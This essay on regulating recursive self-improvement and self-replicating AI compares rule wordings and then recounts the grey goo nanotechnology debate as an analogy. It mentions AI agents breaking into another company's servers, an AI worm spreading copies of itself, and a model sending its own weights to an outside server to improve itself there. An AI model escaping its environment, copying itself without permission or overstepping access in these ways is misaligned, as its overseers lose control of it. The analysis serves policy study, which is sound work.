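In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the institute, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Regulating configurations is promising because the same model can be safe in one and risky in another. A model might suggest a training run for an engineer to start, or it might have permission to start runs itself. An inspector could check who holds that permission and how much computing power a model can use before it needs further approval.

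Such an inspector would currently have little data to work with. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list three things that nobody reports systematically: how much of the research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's own ideas. All three would help an inspector. Suppose models write 90% of the code at one laboratory but people choose every experiment, while at another laboratory models write half the code and choose most of the experiments. Counting code would make the first laboratory look more automated, even though the second has handed over more of the decisions.

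Securities law has prompted some disclosure about research automation. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post that an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company with no plans to sell shares to the public would not have had this reason to publish such a warning.

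In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the policy group Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that if slowing AI becomes necessary, governments should first specify when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Above that threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers want any measure to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and they are unsure whether slowing down would be worthwhile. A company could cross the threshold even if none of its models could copy itself.

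*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two risks but also describes how they interact. It treats automated AI development as a threshold of its own, and points out that a model that sent its own weights to an outside server could then improve itself there. Xudong Pan, the first author of the Fudan replication studies, contributed to the paper. The abstract describes the scientists' 2024 warning as one about autonomous AI research and development, and leaves out copying.

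### Two prohibitions in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit AI systems that improve AI systems and, separately, systems that can break out of their environment. It has no separate prohibition on copying, which would be restricted mainly when a copy ended up somewhere its owner had not allowed.

A regulator could apply these two prohibitions, without further definitions, to five cases, and then check whether the recital's phrase about copying or training other models covers the same cases. The recital only identifies a risk to consider, but the comparison would show what each wording includes.

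| Case | Recital 110's phrase | *A Narrow Path*'s two prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| A large model trains a small spam filter | Included | Unclear, since it creates an AI system but may not improve one |
| An agent rewrites one of its own tools and works better | Left out | Forbidden by the first, if improving itself counts |
| An agent copies itself to a server that its owner rented for it | Included | Allowed |
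| Agents break into another company's servers and leave no copy | Left out | Forbidden by the second |
| A laboratory's model designs and trains most of its successor | Included | Forbidden by the first |

To enforce the prohibition on breaking out, a regulator would have to measure how well a model can get past the barriers around it. It could do this before release by putting the model in a closed network and trying to provoke an escape. The rule would have applied to the July agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It would not cover a criminal who deliberately ran a self-copying agent on rented machines, because an agent that goes where its owner sends it has not broken out. The ban might also wrongly cover a very capable security-testing tool, because it is designed to find ways past barriers.

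The prohibition on AI systems that improve AI systems would require the regulator to trace what one model had contributed to another. John Thickstun said in an Associated Press explainer, also published by Mint, that developers have for years used older models to help write code for newer ones. Read literally, the prohibition would ban that practice, and probably also the use of a model to remove duplicate pages from training data. If the regulator counted only systems that did the whole job alone, the rule would miss a laboratory where people still approved each run but no longer understood the reasons for it.

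Hyperdimensional warns against this kind of overreach, comparing it to a climate movement that came to oppose energy use in general. The post says fear of runaway improvement could lead to policies that "pathologize" the use of AI to improve AI, which has long been normal practice. But it also supports laws to keep people in practical control of how AI companies develop their models. A ban on handing over that control would be narrower than ControlAI's, but it would still need a test of practical control. Signed approvals would not be enough, for the same reasons as with the Global Call.

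### The case for broad wording

A good reason to word rules broadly, despite complaints about vagueness, is that companies can evade precise ones. If a law defined automated research as research in which an AI system starts the training run, a laboratory could have its models do everything else and ask an employee to start the run. If it defined self-replication as copying weights, it would miss most copies of the AI worm, which consisted only of a scaffold, without the weights. The Code tries to prevent this by asking signatories to interpret its terms according to their purpose, so that the text remains "effective, relevant, and future-proof". Where there is doubt about the lists of risks, signatories are supposed to consider how likely and how severe the harm would be.

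Broad wording also stays usable longer. The chairs suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, and a precise definition of automated research from 2025 might not have fitted the work AI was doing by late 2026.

A list that includes everyone's main concern is also easier to agree on than one that leaves some out. The chairs worked through several drafts with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts, and describe "difficult trade-offs". Countries have found it easiest to agree on texts that are even more general. MIRI reports that thirty countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which calls in general terms for safe AI and international cooperation. The drawback, as Habryka feared with the Global Call, is that signatories can have different rules in mind and may discover this only when they have to enforce the text.

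Vague wording is a bigger problem in a prohibition than in a list of dangers to assess. An unnecessary item on such a list means some extra testing for a company and a few more pages in a report, but the same item in a prohibition could stop a cloud service from starting another instance of a model or a programmer from using AI to fix a training script. The EU's broad list is therefore easier to defend than ControlAI's equally broad ban, or than the Beijing scientists' clause would be if it became law.

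Even a rule that requires companies to assess their models can be too vague, since a company might test thoroughly for copying and write only one paragraph about research automation. The EU could correct this without amending the Act or the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with guidance from the AI Office. In that guidance, the AI Office could ask for separate results on copying and research automation while keeping both in the "loss of control" category.

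## The grey goo controversy over self-replicating nanomachines

Researchers in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, struggled with a ban on self-copying machines before people drafting rules for AI did. A quarter of a century ago, they were arguing about machines that might copy themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth, a danger called "grey goo". The dispute was much more about copying than improvement, and it led engineers to work out how a factory could build more factories without being able to spread.

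### Assemblers and the need for copies

The engineer Eric Drexler brought molecular assemblers to public attention in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler would be a microscopic machine that followed instructions to join molecules in chosen positions, much as a factory robot joins parts. With the right program, it could build almost anything, including another assembler.

Copying had a practical purpose, because one assembler makes almost nothing. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) estimated that a basic assembler would weigh about 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms and might build its own weight in 100 seconds. At that rate, it would need almost two trillion years to make a kilogram of material. If the assemblers first made more assemblers, doubling their number every 100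 seconds, they would together weigh a kilogram in about an hour and forty minutes.

Drexler also described how this could go wrong. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the concern back to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Drexler's replicators would kill by eating and multiplying, and would not have to be intelligent or get any better at what they did.

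Twenty years later, in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) pointed out that he had explained in the original book why sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials and so be "useful but harmless". He blamed the later scare on a misreading. That is only partly fair, because the same book also warned about omnivorous replicators, and readers are more likely to remember the threat of a devoured planet than a remark about materials. Novelists took up the idea. University of Toronto Magazine cites Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and infect people.

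### How fast the replicators could spread

Freitas tried to calculate what would limit such machines. If the only limit were a copying time of 100 seconds, the descendants of one replicator would convert the carbon in all living things into more replicators in about 7,600 seconds (a little over two hours), but real replicators would face other obstacles.

| Obstacle | Effect on the spread |
|---|---|
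| Distance | At 10 metres a second, roughly the average wind speed, the spread takes 30 days from one release site but only 6 hours from 10,000 |
| Scarce elements | Copying could take up to 41 times as long while the machines gather enough sulphur |
| Regrowth | Replicators that consume less than somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year might never overtake new growth |
| Waste heat | The spread takes about 20 months if the machines add only about 4 °C to global warming |

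Heat is the most important of these limits, because releasing the machines in more places would not avoid it. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would give off about 100 megajoules. Even if they worked fast enough to heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about 12 days. Drexler's "matter of days" therefore requires much more efficient chemistry. With a thousandfold improvement, the last doubling could take about 17 minutes, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

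He concluded that watchful authorities would have time to respond. If the replicators kept the average surface temperature below 27 °C, heat would begin to slow them when they made up only 0.001% of the mass of living things, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. But leaving out travel time, they would reach that 0.001%, about 50 million tonnes, in less than two hours. Seven months would be enough only if people already had a way to destroy the machines.

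In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing list reply, Hal Finney (2000) raised several concerns about Freitas's paper but thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a debate that "has too often been about generalities". Those numbers, however, depend on guesses about machines that nobody had built.

A replicator that could digest every kind of living thing would have to be very complex, so Freitas thought it highly unlikely to arise by accident. It would not need to be able to make anything except itself. He thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a much simpler machine that ate only a uniform, energy-rich material such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Such a machine could spread along the world's roads and leave forests unharmed.

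### Joy's "amplifying factor"

In April 2000, the same month as that paper, Bill Joy's magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* extended the fear of self-replication beyond nanotechnology. Joy (2000) wrote that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines "share a dangerous amplifying factor: They can self-replicate". He reasoned that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so his alarm was hard to dismiss as hostility to technology.

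Joy had good reason to group the three technologies. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, at least at first, but he expected that a small group with enough knowledge could misuse the new technologies, and that self-replication would then turn a small release into a large one.

Self-replication explains much less of the danger from robots, even in Joy's own article. Joy quotes a scenario in which people let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines make better ones, until switching them off would be suicidal. In another, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, competing robot industries drive up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford to live. Neither scenario requires robots that copy themselves, since human workers could build them all.

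Joy also conflates copying with improvement. Once an intelligent robot exists, he writes, it is "only a small step" to one that can make "evolved copies of itself". An evolved copy is not an exact copy, and making a better robot requires design work or many generations of selection. Joy leaves out that work, and 24 years later the Beijing clause on systems that "copy or improve" themselves left it out too.

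His account of nanotechnology contains a similar jump. Physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, but in 1999 a colleague told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. This changed his mind about nanotechnology in general, and he predicted that the breakthrough needed for assemblers would probably come within 20 years, even though molecular circuits, which can make computers smaller, cannot build anything.

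Joy worried much less about software. He thought replication on a computer network was a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or brought down the network. That now looks too relaxed, given that the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. But he was right that copies of a program damage the physical world only through whatever is connected to the computers they run on.

Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous research altogether. Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. They also thought effective defences were feasible, though difficult to develop. Joy objected that a defensive shield of nanomachines would itself be dangerous.

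### Drexler and Smalley

Others doubted that assemblers could exist at all. The most prominent was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. According to the subtitle of his September 2001 article in *Scientific American*, the world would "never" see Drexler's tiny robots.

Smalley had two main objections. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to manage every atom near the reaction site, and there would not be room for that many manipulators. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also expected atoms to stick to a manipulator when it tried to release them, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem. Drexler and seven colleagues replied that an assembler would not have to hold each atom separately. Cells build proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines that bring the right parts together so that they react.

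Drexler followed this with open letters in 2003. He ended one by quoting Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong".

The last exchange appeared that December in *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), which introduced the two men as among nanotechnology's biggest advocates. Smalley now asked whether an assembler would use something like enzymes. If so, he argued, it would presumably need water, and chemistry in water cannot produce many of the materials Drexler had promised. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water or enzymes, by holding reactive molecules in position mechanically. Smalley did not believe pushing molecules together would be enough to control how they reacted.

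Drexler and Smalley were partly arguing about different machines. Drexler was defending factories with fixed equipment, while Smalley kept returning to the self-replicating robot and accused Drexler of frightening children. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, quotes Baum's observation that Smalley's objections went beyond science, because Smalley thought speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. If a molecular factory and a runaway robot are treated as the same machine, proving the robot impossible would remove the fear but also rule out the factory.

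Drexler later claimed that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council found that the performance of such manufacturing systems could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. This finding supports neither Smalley's "never" nor confidence that Drexler's factories would work.

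### Factories that make factories

By then Drexler had long abandoned the free-floating assembler because he had concluded that tiny self-replicating machines would be needlessly complex and inefficient. In 1992 he published designs for manufacturing systems that would fit on a desk. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler explained what this change in design meant for grey goo.

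Their nanofactory would hold its molecular machinery in fixed positions inside a box. It would take prepared chemicals from a supply line and receive power and instructions from outside. It could make the parts of a second nanofactory, so its owner could increase production exponentially. But neither factory could move, feed on natural materials or gradually mutate.

Drexler expected a 10-kilogram factory to make 10 kilograms of products within hours. If each factory took five hours to build another, one factory would become 1,024 after 50 hours. This growth would be as explosive as grey goo in its early stages, but the owner would have to deliver more than ten tonnes of chemicals and install 1,023 new machines, and the growth would stop if the deliveries did.

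A process called exponential assembly separates the functions even more clearly. In the version that Freitas and Merkle describe, tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, starting with one and doubling in number until the surfaces are full. The arms do not make their own parts, which come from the same kind of process that makes computer chips, and they receive power and control signals from outside. Engineers call a design a "broadcast architecture" if its instructions come from outside, and a "vitamin architecture" if the machine depends on parts or substances it can't make or find for itself. Freitas and Merkle consider a system with both features "inherently safe".

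A machine's ability to produce things and its ability to spread are separate design choices. A nanofactory can produce all kinds of goods, including more nanofactories, without being able to spread. The tyre-eating replicator could spread but would produce only copies of itself.

Somebody could still combine the two abilities, since a nanofactory might build a free-living replicator if its owner supplied the design. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try, but they still wanted to prohibit such machines. The argument about motives is the weakest part of their case, since people have written destructive computer viruses for no obvious gain. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to build than grey goo and more likely to attract investment. Even if the factory itself were safe, governments could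 use it to arm themselves very quickly.

The Foresight Institute had already turned the distinction into design rules. Its guidelines, first published in 2000, prohibit artificial replicators that can replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also discourage designs that can evolve and call for records for tracing replicating systems. Recommended safeguards include dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, dependence on broadcast instructions, and a built-in expiry date. The guidelines therefore accept copying if it depends on something people control. However, compliance was voluntary, so the guidelines would not have restrained anyone who wanted to build a weapon.

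In July 2004, a few weeks after *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* appeared, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a government-commissioned report on nanotechnology. They found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about nanoparticles and nanotubes, extremely small particles and fibres that cannot copy themselves but might be harmful to inhale. Companies were already producing both, and the academies recommended avoiding their release into the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more.

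### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drexler and Joy both connected nanomachines with AI. In his 1986 book, Drexler named both replicating assemblers and thinking machines as threats to life on Earth, and Joy treated self-replication as a danger that robots and nanomachines share. Neither was writing about language models that copy their weights, so applying the dispute to those models goes beyond what they argued.

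| What copying requires | A nanofactory builds another | A free-living nanoreplicator | An AI model installs itself on a hacked server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An outside computer sends them | The machine carries them | The model transfers its weights and scaffold |
| Materials | The owner supplies prepared chemicals | Living things | A computer with enough memory and a suitable processor |
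| Energy | The owner's power supply | Living things or sunlight | The server owner's electricity |
| Movement | None | Wind or flight | The internet |

The model in the last column resembles the free-living replicator more than the factory, because it brings its own instructions and takes everything else from other people. A model without access to its own weights is closer to the factory. Most copies of the AI worm fell in between, because they relied on a model on another machine. Cutting off access to that model would have stopped them, much as switching off the signal would stop a broadcast architecture.

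An AI rule modelled on the Foresight guidelines would allow copying as long as the copies depend on machines or instructions that people can withhold. This is close to the more workable reading of the Beijing clause, in which a person controls a barrier that the system cannot get past. Such a rule would be hard to apply to open-weight models. The nanotechnologists had the advantage of choosing a safe design before any self-replicating machine existed.

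Grey goo would make each copy of itself from living matter, so the number of copies would directly measure the damage. Another copy of an AI model uses electricity and somebody's processor, but to cause a catastrophe, the copies would also have to do something else, such as attack essential services. Calculations like those in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* could therefore estimate how quickly a population of models might grow, but not how dangerous it would be.

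The history of grey goo is a poor reason to dismiss self-replicating AI. Nobody has built an assembler, although Joy thought the breakthrough would probably come by about 2020. But software is easy to copy, and researchers have already seen models copy themselves in laboratory tests. Even for nanomachines, the later work showed only that useful manufacturing did not require a runaway replicator, not that one was impossible.

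A vivid scare may also affect how people discuss related ideas. According to Drexler, the leaders of American nanotechnology came to see his proposals as "a single blob of inflammatory ideas", and molecular manufacturing was taboo in the United States for a decade. The Foresight Institute likewise complained that none of the roughly two dozen presentations at a government nanotechnology conference in 2003 discussed it. Both had a stake in the matter, and Smalley's doubts about the chemistry could also explain the lack of interest. A similar mistake is possible with AI. If a critic shows that a replication experiment was too easy, as several have, readers might think this also answers worries about recursive self-improvement.

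Apart from Joy's "evolved copies", the nanotechnology dispute hardly dealt with self-improvement. An exact copy of a grey goo replicator would be as dangerous as the original. The closest parallel to a company whose models help to build their successors is probably the nanofactory, which stays where its owner puts it but can still increase production at a compounding rate. Phoenix and Drexler thought such a factory would not run wild, but they worried about what people would order it to make. A rule against escape would not restrict those orders or an AI company's approved research. The parallel is imperfect because a nanofactory would work from a blueprint, whereas nobody has a blueprint for a better model.
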